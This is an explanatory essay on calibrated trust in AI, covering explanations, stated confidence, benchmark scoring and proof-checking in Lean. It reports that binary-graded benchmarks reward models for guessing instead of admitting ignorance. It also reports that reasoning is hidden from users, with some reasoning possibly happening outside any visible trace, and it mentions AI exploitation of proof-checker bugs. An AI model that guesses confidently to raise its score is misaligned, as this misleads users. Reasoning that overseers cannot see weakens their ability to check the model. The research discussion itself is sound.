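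Trust seems to predict whether people accept AI advice better than it predicts whether they can tell good advice from bad. Schemmer and colleagues found that people who trusted the AI more had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance, though both effects were small. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people with higher trust accepted more of the wrong ingredients the AI suggested but not significantly more of the right ones. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted and liked least. A company that chose the design users preferred could therefore end up with the one that misled them most.

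Most researchers in this tradition would accept the criticism and say it is a reason to measure behaviour. A single rating of a whole system cannot show whether a person trusts its right answers more than its wrong ones. Questionnaires can still help explain why someone accepted an answer, or show whether people will put up with a design that makes them work harder.

Behaviour is harder to score when the AI is a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people seldom accept or reject a chatbot's whole reply. They may take one paragraph, rewrite another and keep asking questions, and the conversation may influence how they see the problem before they have formed their own view. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the AI's text remains in a person's final draft, how the AI's influence develops over a conversation and whether the person checks its sources.

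In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible errors in a chatbot's replies and recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who used it to answer quiz questions, summarise an article and plan a trip. People who let few errors through tended to read the task carefully first and edit what they pasted. Those who let many through copied whole sections, and often accepted false information even after hesitating and asking the chatbot about it. These are correlations, so making people edit more would not necessarily make them catch more errors. Researchers also need planted errors to establish who overrelied, which limits the method to tasks where they know what is false.

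### Whether calibrated trust is the right goal

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to using calibrated trust as a general goal. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI system recommends the left path because it is shorter. But the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker was right to trust the AI about the distance, but the decision still turned out badly. Waiting for the fog to clear or turning back might have been better, but neither answers the question of which path is shorter.

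Benk and Sokol borrow a distinction from decision theory between small and large worlds. In a small world, people can list the options and their possible consequences, even if they do not know the probabilities. In a large world, some of the options, consequences or even goals are unknown. Calibrating trust requires a small world, because someone must be able to tell whether the AI's output was correct. It also requires stable goals, but a conversation with an AI may change what a person wants. Benk and Sokol add that following an AI's recommendation is a form of delegation, which is only one way to handle a difficult choice. People can also follow a rule or proceed in small, reversible steps, and an AI could help them choose among these strategies or work out what their goals are.

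Benk and Sokol still accept trust calibration for well-defined problems. The student's physics problem is well defined because the field in the cavity has a single correct value, but choosing what to study at university is not a well-defined problem. Benk and Sokol argue that researchers have extended the idea of trust calibration from industrial control rooms to medicine, law and personal advice without examining whether it still applies. They also argue that experiments obscure the difficulty by turning open questions into ones with a known answer.

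A defender of calibrated trust could reply that the concept only needs a more precise definition. Guo and colleagues, for example, compare people with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the available information. Benk and Sokol answer that this comparison requires known payoffs and outcomes, so it works only after someone has settled what the decision is about.

A stronger reply is that people still have to choose whether to rely on AI in a large world. If the AI suggests waiting for the fog to clear, the hiker still has to judge whether to take the suggestion seriously. This reply defends the view that people must learn when to rely on AI, but it does not defend the measures, because nobody can calculate relative AI reliance without knowing which suggestions were right.

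For open questions, Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by whether people achieve what they wanted. By that standard, the hiker overrelied, even though the AI's answer was correct and the choice may have been sensible given what the hiker knew. Benk and Sokol would instead judge how the hiker reached the decision, but they concede that most people would find it absurd to call a choice successful when it ended in a head injury.

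## The view that AI should show its reasoning

A user who knows how often an AI system fails still has to decide whether to trust a particular answer. Researchers who want AI to show its reasoning argue that this gives the user something to examine and, if necessary, dispute. Suppose a bank's AI system recommends refusing a loan because it counted a payment as missed. An applicant who is told this can produce the receipt, but one who is told only the decision can do little to challenge it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) points to a provision in the European Union's data protection law that describes a "right to explanation" for people significantly affected by automated decisions.

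Visible steps also help people locate an error. If the third of ten steps is wrong, a reader can keep the first two and redo the rest, or ask a teacher about that step alone. A confidence score of 80% doesn't show where the error might be.

Checking a solution can also take much less effort than finding one. Working out by hand whether 8,051 is prime takes a long series of divisions, but once someone has written 83 × 97 = 8,051, a single multiplication shows that it isn't prime. If the AI searches and a person checks, the two together can do better than either alone, even when the AI is often wrong.

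### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice rather than an unavoidable bias. In their account, people can accept the AI's answer, solve the problem alone or use an explanation to check the answer, and they tend to choose whichever seems to offer the most benefit for the effort.

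Suppose a right answer is worth 10 points, the AI is right 80% of the time, and a person who works through the problem always gets it right. Accepting every answer earns 8 points on average. If solving the problem takes effort worth 1 point, the person nets 9 points by solving it, so they do, and an explanation changes nothing. If the effort is worth 4 points, solving it nets only 6, so a person without an explanation accepts the AI's answer.

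Suppose the AI now adds an explanation that takes 1 point of effort to check and always reveals a wrong answer. The person loses 1 point every time and another 4 in the 20% of cases where the AI is wrong, which leaves 10 − 1 − 0.8 = 8.2 points. Checking is now slightly better than accepting. But if the explanation takes 3 points of effort to check, only 6.2 points remain, and the person goes back to accepting everything.

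Experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help, broadly fit this account. A highlighted route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes but not in smaller ones, and written directions helped no more than the answer alone. People also accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. However, whenever the AI was wrong, its route visibly crossed a wall, so anyone who followed the line would find the mistake, and few real explanations expose errors so reliably.

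If the AI in the example were right 95% of the time, accepting every answer would earn 9.5 points, while checking would earn only 8.8. On this account, users of such an accurate system would have good reason to ignore even a clear explanation, unless a mistake lost them far more points than a right answer earned.

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. They compare two explanations that both highlight a passage of text. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to verify where Albert Einstein was born, but highlighted praise for a film's special effects is not enough to verify that a review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

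Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 results from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and all five showed synergy. There was no synergy in 21 of the other 24. In the last three, people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, so this neat split is weaker evidence than it looks.

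Verification also depends on what the reader knows. Fok and Weld draw on research into how groups solve problems, which found that people who cannot find a solution must still know enough to recognise one. The student with the charged ball may recognise only some of the steps. Even a reader who finds a mistake may not learn the answer. For example, a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no way out, so the reader then has to solve the maze from scratch.

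Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision. A proof is just as good if the mathematician guessed the theorem before proving it.

### How explanations are made

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME, a method designed to work even when nobody can read a classifier's inner workings. LIME makes altered copies of a case, runs the classifier on each and fits a simple model to the results.

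Take a loan applicant with a low income, high debts and a missed payment, whom the bank's system gives an 80% probability of refusal. LIME can replace any of these three features with a typical applicant's value, which makes eight versions of the application:

| Income | Debts | Payment record | Probability of refusal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Missed payment | 80% | 1 |
| Typical | High | Missed payment | 70% | 1/2 |
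| Low | Typical | Missed payment | 20% | 1/2 |
| Low | High | Typical | 35% | 1/2 |
| Typical | Typical | Missed payment | 10% | 1/4 |
| Typical | High | Typical | 25% | 1/4 |
| Low | Typical | Typical | 20% | 1/4 |
| Typical | Typical | Typical | 10% | 1/8 |

The weights make versions that resemble the real applicant count for more. LIME then looks for a formula of this kind:

estimated probability = a + b × (low income) + c × (high debts) + d × (missed payment)

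Each feature counts as 1 if the version keeps the applicant's own value and 0 if it has the typical one. LIME chooses a, b, c and d to make the following total, added up over all the versions, as small as possible:

weight × (system's probability − estimated probability)²

Here the best fit is a = −10, b = 10, c = 45 and d = 30 percentage points. The explanation would therefore list high debts as the main reason for refusal (+45), then the missed payment (+30) and the low income (+10).

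For the real applicant, the formula gives 75%, close to the system's 80%. For someone typical in every respect, it gives −10%, which is impossible. Ribeiro and colleagues call such an explanation locally faithful because it approximates the system near one case but not everywhere. Such an explanation can also hide how features interact. In the table, the missed payment makes no difference when debts are typical, but the formula still assigns it 30 points.

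For text, LIME removes words and highlights those that mattered most. For photographs, it greys out patches. Most inputs have too many features to try every combination, so LIME tries a random sample. Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 altered copies per explanation in their tests on product reviews. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty, since a different sample can produce a different explanation.

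Language models can write out steps in ordinary language, known as a chain of thought. Researchers first got models to do this by giving them worked examples or adding an instruction such as "let's think step by step". Their aim was to improve the answers rather than to inform readers. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compares 25 methods, including ones that make a model plan first or split a problem into smaller ones. Researchers had judged nearly all of them by the accuracy of the model's answers.

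A math problem from the study by Palod and colleagues shows how a trace differs from the other kinds of displayed reasoning. The problem is to integrate x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2, and DeepSeek R1 correctly answered π²/4 − 2. In its trace, R1 states a symmetry rule that removes the eˣ, derives the rule again to check that it applies, and works out the remaining integral line by line.

The summary had to be under 250 words. It keeps the symmetry rule but replaces most of the working with "After performing the necessary calculations", so a reader cannot check the missing steps.

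The after-the-fact explanation came from a model that had not seen the trace, but it sets out the full integration more briefly than the trace does. It is probably the easiest of the three to check.

For a two-sided explanation, the same model had to explain why the answer might be right and why it might be wrong. In this case the answer was right, so the reasons against it were mistakes that someone could have made. For example, a sign error in one integral would give π²/4 + 2, another of the options. A reader can learn from this which step to check, but not whether the step is wrong. Participants accepted wrong answers least often with two-sided explanations.

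### What users of leading products see

In late 2026, users of the leading commercial products mostly see summaries of the AI's reasoning or no reasoning. According to the Amazon Web Services guide *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while Claude 4 models return a summary. Anthropic now sends developers the full text only in encrypted form, and some of its models may refuse requests to repeat their reasoning in the answer. Palod and colleagues report that Google also appears to show summaries.

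People who run a downloadable model themselves can usually read its whole trace. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to display the trace for its downloadable models, but adds that the models OpenAI hosts do not offer this.

Anthropic says it uses summaries to prevent misuse. One likely concern is distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's output. *Why Hiding Chain-of-Thought Alone Doesn’t Stop Distillation Attacks* (Smirnov, 2026) describes distillation as a primary security threat to AI companies, though its title indicates that hiding the reasoning is not a complete defence. Anthropic also says that leaving out the reasoning text lets the answer start appearing sooner. Summaries also save readers time, since a trace of 20,000 tokens would take most people about an hour to read.

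Some users object when a system hides its reasoning. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna (2026) describes searching the logs of Anthropic's programming tool for the model's reasoning and finding an encrypted block with no readable text. McCanna warns readers to remember this before promising anyone an audit trail. The objection is strong when someone needs a record of why a system acted as it did, but weaker when someone only wants to judge an answer, because a complete argument written afterwards could serve that purpose.

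Even full traces may become less informative. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed a news report about plans for an OpenAI model that would do some of its reasoning outside the usual sequence of steps. A written trace could not fully record such reasoning.

### Three aims that need different evidence

People who call for visible reasoning may want it to help a user judge one answer, an observer predict what a system will do, or a developer find its faults. An explanation that serves one of these aims may not serve the others. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* similarly separates how understandable an explanation seems, how useful it is and how faithful it is.

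To show that explanations help users judge an answer, researchers need to measure both overreliance and underreliance, with and without explanations. They should also show another group the AI's confidence instead of an explanation, to test whether a single number works as well. An explanation need not be faithful to help users judge an answer. LIME's account of the loan decision could expose a payment that the bank recorded wrongly, but it describes only how the system weighs the facts, so it would not help a bank employee verify that the applicant will fail to repay.

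To show that explanations help people predict a system, researchers should ask people what it will do in new cases, and compare those who saw explanations with those who saw only its answers. An unfaithful explanation can lead people to make bad predictions. Someone who relied on LIME's formula, for example, would wrongly expect a missed payment to count against an applicant with typical debts.

Ribeiro and colleagues came close to such a test with two classifiers that sorted texts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The first was 94% accurate on the original test data and the second 89%, but the first relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting" in message headers. On new web pages, the first was 57% accurate and the second 69%. People with no expertise in machine learning usually identified the second classifier as the better one from explanations. Everyone saw explanations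 of some kind, so the experiment does not show how well people would have chosen from the classifiers' answers alone.

Researchers can test whether explanations help developers by planting a fault in a system and measuring how often developers find it, how many false alarms they raise and whether their repairs improve the system. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed 10 of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After they saw which parts of each photograph had influenced the prediction, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Seeing the same photographs a second time may also have helped the students notice the snow. They never judged a sound classifier, so the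 experiment did not measure how often students given explanations would raise false alarms.

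## The view that AI should state how sure it is

Reading a probability takes very little knowledge or effort compared with checking an explanation. People who know nothing about atmospheric physics can use a forecast of a 70% chance of rain to decide whether to hold a wedding outdoors, as long as it rains on about 70% of days with that forecast. Researchers who want AI systems to state their confidence argue that an accurate probability would be just as useful to someone who cannot judge an AI's reasoning.

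Suppose the student with the charged ball would lose 10 marks for a wrong answer, and that getting the right answer from a teacher takes effort worth 1 mark. If the AI's answer has a probability p of being right, accepting it loses 10 × (1 − p) marks on average, which is less than 1 only if p is above 90%. The student can therefore accept an answer at 95% and take one at 60% to the teacher, without following the physics. Another student with more to lose can apply a higher cut-off to the same numbers. In *Confidence Bench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues point out that programs can also use these numbers to send doubtful questions to a stronger model or to a person.

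All of this requires accurate numbers, and also people who act on them sensibly, which is a separate question.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration has to hold at every level of confidence, so 60% of the answers that an AI system gives with 60% confidence should be right, and 90% of those it gives with 90%. The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, often ten equal ranges, and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

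expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (answers in the group / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

The Brier score, which weather forecasters use, instead averages the squared error of the confidence in each separate answer. A lower score is better on both measures.

Suppose three AI systems each answer the same ten questions and get eight right:

| System | Stated confidence | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
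|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on all ten answers | 0 | 0.16 |
| B | 100% on six right answers, 50% on two right and two wrong ones | 0 | 0.10 |
| C | 90% on the eight right answers, 60% on the two wrong ones | 0.20 | 0.08 |

System A is perfectly calibrated, and its stated confidence of 80% may help someone decide whether to use it at all, but a user who has time to check only two answers can't tell which two to check. System B is also calibrated, and its user can accept six answers and check four. System C has the worst calibration error of the three, yet anyone who noticed that its wrong answers all had a stated confidence of 60% could avoid every mistake.

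The systems differ in discrimination, which here means how well an AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. System A scores 50%, no better than a coin toss, B scores 87.5% and C scores 100%. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, so it is the better choice if a study reports only one number.

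### Where a confidence figure comes from

Developers can use a language model's probabilities for the next token as a measure of confidence. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with "C" after giving that token a probability of 0.7, its confidence is 70%. For longer answers, Yeh, Dong and colleagues take the geometric mean of the token probabilities in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), so that an answer does not score low merely because it is long. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give the cube root of 0.36, or 71%.

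Token probabilities measure how likely a particular wording is, so a model may split its probability between "uniform" and "constant" even though either would correctly describe the field in the cavity. Written reasoning causes a worse problem, as Michael, BenShushan and colleagues found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026). Once a trace contains "therefore the answer should be: C", the model will probably write C next, so a high probability for C shows little about whether the reasoning was sound. Later training can also distort the probabilities. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but less so after reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding good output. Many companies also do not give outsiders these probabilities.

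Asking the model for a number from 0 to 100 is simpler and works with any system. But the number is just more generated text, and it tends to fall on a few familiar values. Michael and colleagues found that 91% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61% for reasoning models. When Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from three small open models on a set of mathematics problems, fewer than 5% of the answers came with a confidence below 50%. The figures clustered at high values for both right and wrong answers.

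Models can also express confidence in words such as "probably" or "I believe", which many people find easier to use than numbers, but readers disagree about what probability such words imply. Yeh and colleagues therefore represented the confidence of a sentence as a range of likely interpretations and corrected the average of that range using questions with known answers. A language model then rewrote the sentence with more suitable hedges. They used language models to judge how confident each sentence sounded, so human readers may interpret the rewritten sentences differently.

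The remaining source of a confidence figure is agreement among repeated answers. A developer asks the same question many times, groups the answers by meaning and uses the share in the largest group as the confidence. If the model concludes that the field is uniform in seven of ten attempts at the student's problem, the confidence is 70%. This works well when a model has no information and its guesses vary. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and got three different dates, all wrong.

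Estimating confidence from how often repeated answers agree works badly when a model repeats the same mistake. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts it answered either 2 or 3, so at least five attempts agreed on the same wrong number, and the method would have given that number a confidence of 50% or more. Repeated sampling also multiplies the computation needed, and grouping long answers by meaning usually takes another model, which can make mistakes too.

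### Why models guess

A model can learn to spell from patterns in its training text, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues, at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, prove that a model trained only to imitate text should get such facts wrong at a rate of at least roughly the share that appeared only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appeared only once, they would expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

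A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", and developers train models further after the imitation stage partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after this training because of how the field grades them. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing is always at least as good as saying "I don't know".

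Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. The first answers "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on those 40, gets four right and scores 64, so it ranks higher despite making 36 false statements. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They conclude that adding a few tests for false statements will not help much while the main tests used to rank models reward guessing.

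Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to tell the model the penalty in advance. Let a right answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0 and a wrong answer lose k points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × k

To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence t, the expected score must be exactly zero when p equals t:

t − (1 − t) × k = 0, so k = t / (1 − t)

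With this penalty, the expected score for answering is (p − t) / (1 − t), which is positive when p is above t and negative when it is below. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3 and 90% requires 9. With the threshold at 75%, a model that is 60% sure loses 0.6 points on average by answering, and one that is 90% sure gains 0.6.

Some school exams already deduct marks for wrong answers, as did earlier tests of language models. Kalai and colleagues mainly add that the instructions should state the confidence threshold for answering. Otherwise, a model that often declines to answer and one that rarely does may each suit a different penalty, and their ranking depends on a penalty they weren't told. Researchers could also repeat a benchmark's questions at several thresholds and check whether a model answers fewer as the penalty rises.

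Kalai and colleagues support their argument about incentives with mathematics and a survey of benchmarks. The argument is convincing, but they did not test it by training models under both kinds of grading and comparing the results. A penalty also encourages a model to withhold doubtful answers without making it better at identifying them.

### How accurate stated confidence is now

For a benchmark published in July 2026, ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, which they wrote and kept private so that no model could have trained on them. A quarter of the questions ask about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in the bottom. A quarter are calculations, and a quarter ask for particular words in well-known books. The rest have answers that are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a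 kiosk on a certain street corner in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability that its answer was right.

A model that guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. Results for the best models, the worst one and a human volunteer were:

| | Right answers | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
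|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

The two Gemini models belong to the same generation, so a recent release date is no assurance of good calibration.

Accuracy also affects the Brier score. A respondent who always gave their overall accuracy, a, as their confidence would score a × (1 − a), which is about 0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.21 for the volunteer. All three did better than this, the volunteer by the most (about 0.10). By this measure, the volunteer was better than either model at telling which answers were doubtful. However, this was only one person, with internet access and one minute per question. The unknowable questions also make doubtful answers easier to spot than in ordinary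 use, because any answer about the colour of the kiosk is obviously a guess.

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and got 79% right. They were too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have long observed in people.

To separate difficulty from subject matter, Michael and colleagues designed a task in which only the difficulty changes. The model is given a person's sex and an age the person lived to at least. It guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability. The models put the probability of being within one year at 34.2% on average, but the actual probability was 9.6%. For 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the actual probability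 was 92.0%.

Subtracting nine points from every figure would not correct this, because it would make the figures for easy questions less accurate. The errors are also largest on hard problems, where users most need help and a student is more likely to consult an AI. Reasoning models did much better on this task than chat models, with an average calibration error of 0.037 compared with 0.150. Newer models may well have improved further, but good calibration is unusually easy to achieve on a task with a published table of probabilities.

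The latest systems have mostly faced a different test, of whether they decline to answer when they don't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and engineering, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis has since updated. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident. The firm reports what it calls a hallucination rate:

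hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions left unanswered)

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. The figures for leading models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November:

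| Model | Published | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |

A rate of 50% does not mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. The benchmark's main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48. If the updated benchmark still uses the original formulas, Opus got about 65% of all questions right and 17% wrong, so roughly 79% of its definite answers were right. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of all questions right, but about 93% of its definite answers were right. Someone who can look up whatever the AI leaves unanswered would probably prefer Carbon, while someone who needs an answer to every question might prefer Opus.

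The benchmark's main score deducts 1 point for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence by Kalai and colleagues' formula, but the instructions do not mention this threshold. Answering whenever confidence is at least 60% is worthwhile under the scoring rule, yet it still produces many of the wrong answers that raise a model's hallucination rate. Some of the gap between Google's models and the others may therefore come from different thresholds for "confident". Even so, a user who sees only a plain answer would be misled far more often by some of these models than by others.

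### Correcting the stated number

Developers can reward a model for accurate confidence as well as for right answers. One such reward gives 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.99, a wrong one at 90% scores −0.81, and a wrong one at 20% scores −0.04. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, this way, its calibration error fell and its average confidence moved closer to its accuracy, but its confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. System A in the ten-answer examples shows the same pattern.

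Wang and colleagues attribute this to stated confidence being bunched at high values. A model trained by reward learns only from its own outputs, so one that almost never states 30% has little chance to learn that 30% would have received a higher reward. They therefore added an earlier stage, in which the model learns from examples whose confidence figures cover the whole range. Each target is the average of the model's success rate over 50 attempts at the question and the result of the particular attempt, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model solves a problem in 30 of 50 attempts, the target is 80% for its right answers and 30% for its wrong ones. On 16 benchmarks, the extra stage improved both calibration and discrimination with all five reward methods they tried, and reduced accuracy little or not at all.

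Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, instead correct the number while the model runs. They start from the idea that a model's internal activations, which are the numbers its layers compute, may contain better information about its accuracy than the confidence it states. Their method has these steps:

1. The model attempts each of many questions 50 times, which gives its actual success rate on each. Miao and Ungar then fit a probe, a weighted sum of the activations, that predicts this rate before the model begins to answer.
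2. They ask the model to rate its confidence on the same question under 11 different instructions, some of which encourage high ratings and some low ones. The average difference between the activations behind high and low ratings gives a direction. Adding a multiple of it to the activations raises or lowers the stated number.
3. For each new question, they read the probe's prediction and add as much of that direction as it takes to bring the stated number close to the prediction.

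On mathematics problems, this cut the calibration error from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points in Mistral-7B, from 14.9 to 3.7 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen2.5-7B. In Qwen, the pattern of activations that tracked accuracy was almost unrelated to the one that tracked stated confidence. Miao and Ungar conclude that models already contain the information they need to state their confidence accurately but fail to use it.

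A developer who has the probe could show its prediction to the user without changing what the model writes. The probe predicts how often the model solves a question, so it cannot distinguish a lucky attempt from an unlucky one at the same question. The models were also small, the problems all had known answers, and the method requires access to the model's activations.

Miao and Ungar also report that accuracy and stated confidence moved in opposite directions when the model had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one reply. They attribute this to interference from reasoning, but their combined prompt asked for the rating first, so the model stated its confidence before writing out any reasoning. The result doesn't show that a rating given after careful reasoning would be worse, and Michael and colleagues' tests of reasoning models suggest that it may be better.

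### Unusual questions and missing answers

Calibration is measured over a set of answers, and accuracy can vary within that set. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, each with 90% confidence, and 900 are right. If 880 of the 950 answers to routine problems are right, then only 20 of the 50 answers to unusual problems are. The system is perfectly calibrated at 90%, but a user with an unusual problem has a 40% chance of getting a right answer. A charged ball with a cavity is a standard textbook problem, so the student's question is probably in the routine group. A researcher with a new kind of problem may be in the unusual group but would see the same 90% confidence.

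Testing the unusual problems separately would reveal the difference, but someone would have to think of doing so and have enough of them to test. Results from other subjects are a poor substitute. The models Michael and colleagues tested were overconfident on logic puzzles from law-school entrance tests, but nearly all were underconfident on school science questions.

Every measure of calibration also requires known answers. Weather forecasters learn within a day whether they were right, so they can keep scoring themselves on the same kind of forecast that people rely on. AI developers mostly have to measure confidence, and train models to state it better, on questions that someone has already answered. But people often ask an AI because they don't have the answer, and for a new proof or an untested drug, nobody may know the answer until someone checks the proof or tests the drug.

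## The view that AI's work should be checked

Researchers who favour verification argue that people need not trust the source of an output they can check. Checking an answer doesn't require knowing how confident the AI was or how it reached the answer. Suppose an AI system finds that 1,022,117 is 1,009 × 1,013. One multiplication confirms this, whether the system used a clever method, guessed or copied the numbers.

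The argument is strongest where checking a solution takes much less work than finding it. In factoring, this gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. A person who tried prime numbers in order would need 169 divisions to find the factor 1,009 of a seven-digit number. For a 14-digit number, the same method can take more than 600,000 divisions, while checking the answer by multiplying the factors takes only about four times as much work as before.

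Checking one claim about an AI's answer doesn't verify the others. If an AI factors 1,022,117 into 1,009 and 1,013, multiplying them confirms the product but doesn't show that either number is prime. A delivery company can add up the length of a route that an AI proposes, but the total doesn't show that no shorter route exists.

### How a proof assistant works

Few arguments come down to a single multiplication, but proof assistants such as de Bruijn's Automath can check long proofs step by step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, names Lean as the one most popular among mathematicians. It works as follows:

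1. Someone writes the theorem in Lean's language, along with any definitions it needs.
2. A person or an AI writes a proof. It can cite results from Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems.
3. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps and passes them to its kernel, a small program that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

For example, if the library contains a proof that the square of every even number is even, and the user supplies a proof that 6 is even, the kernel will accept that 6² is even. It will reject the same argument for 7² because there is no proof that 7 is even.

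Language models are well suited to writing such proofs despite their mistakes. Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that hallucinations don't matter here, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the AI has to try again. This has made formal proofs much faster to produce. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which AI wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

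Someone has to run the check, even though nobody has to read the proof line by line. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes a check of the Fermat proof, which Anthropic had asked its author to look at. The author's own computer ran out of memory, and the check succeeded only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

A reader who accepts a proof because Lean checked it still relies on the kernel, the axioms and the statement of the theorem. The kernel can contain mistakes. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about number sequences. The disproof was wrong, but both Lean's kernel and nanoda, a separately written checker, accepted it. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that it exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program. Nanoda's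 developers had already fixed theirs, but Kumar used a week-old version. Lean's developers released a fix for the kernel bug an hour after someone reported it.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took the episode as evidence against relying on a second checker, and knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. De Moura describes something close to a counterexample, in which an AI specialised in security later found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel and nanoda, a second checker, caught all of them.

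Lean's developers have since added more checkers. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes one, con-leche, which comes with a proof that its method can never lead to a contradiction. The proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and the official Lean kernel checked the proof, so some circularity remains. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls how mathematicians used con-leche in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

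The axioms are easier to inspect. Most mathematics in Lean uses the same three axioms, and Lean can list the ones any theorem depends on. The list matters because an author can make a proof trivial by adding the desired conclusion as an axiom. *Palomar* (Tao, 2026), which announced a public registry of Lean proofs, includes added axioms among the things to check, along with whether the proof passes and whether the formal statement means what its author claims.

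### A correct proof of the wrong statement

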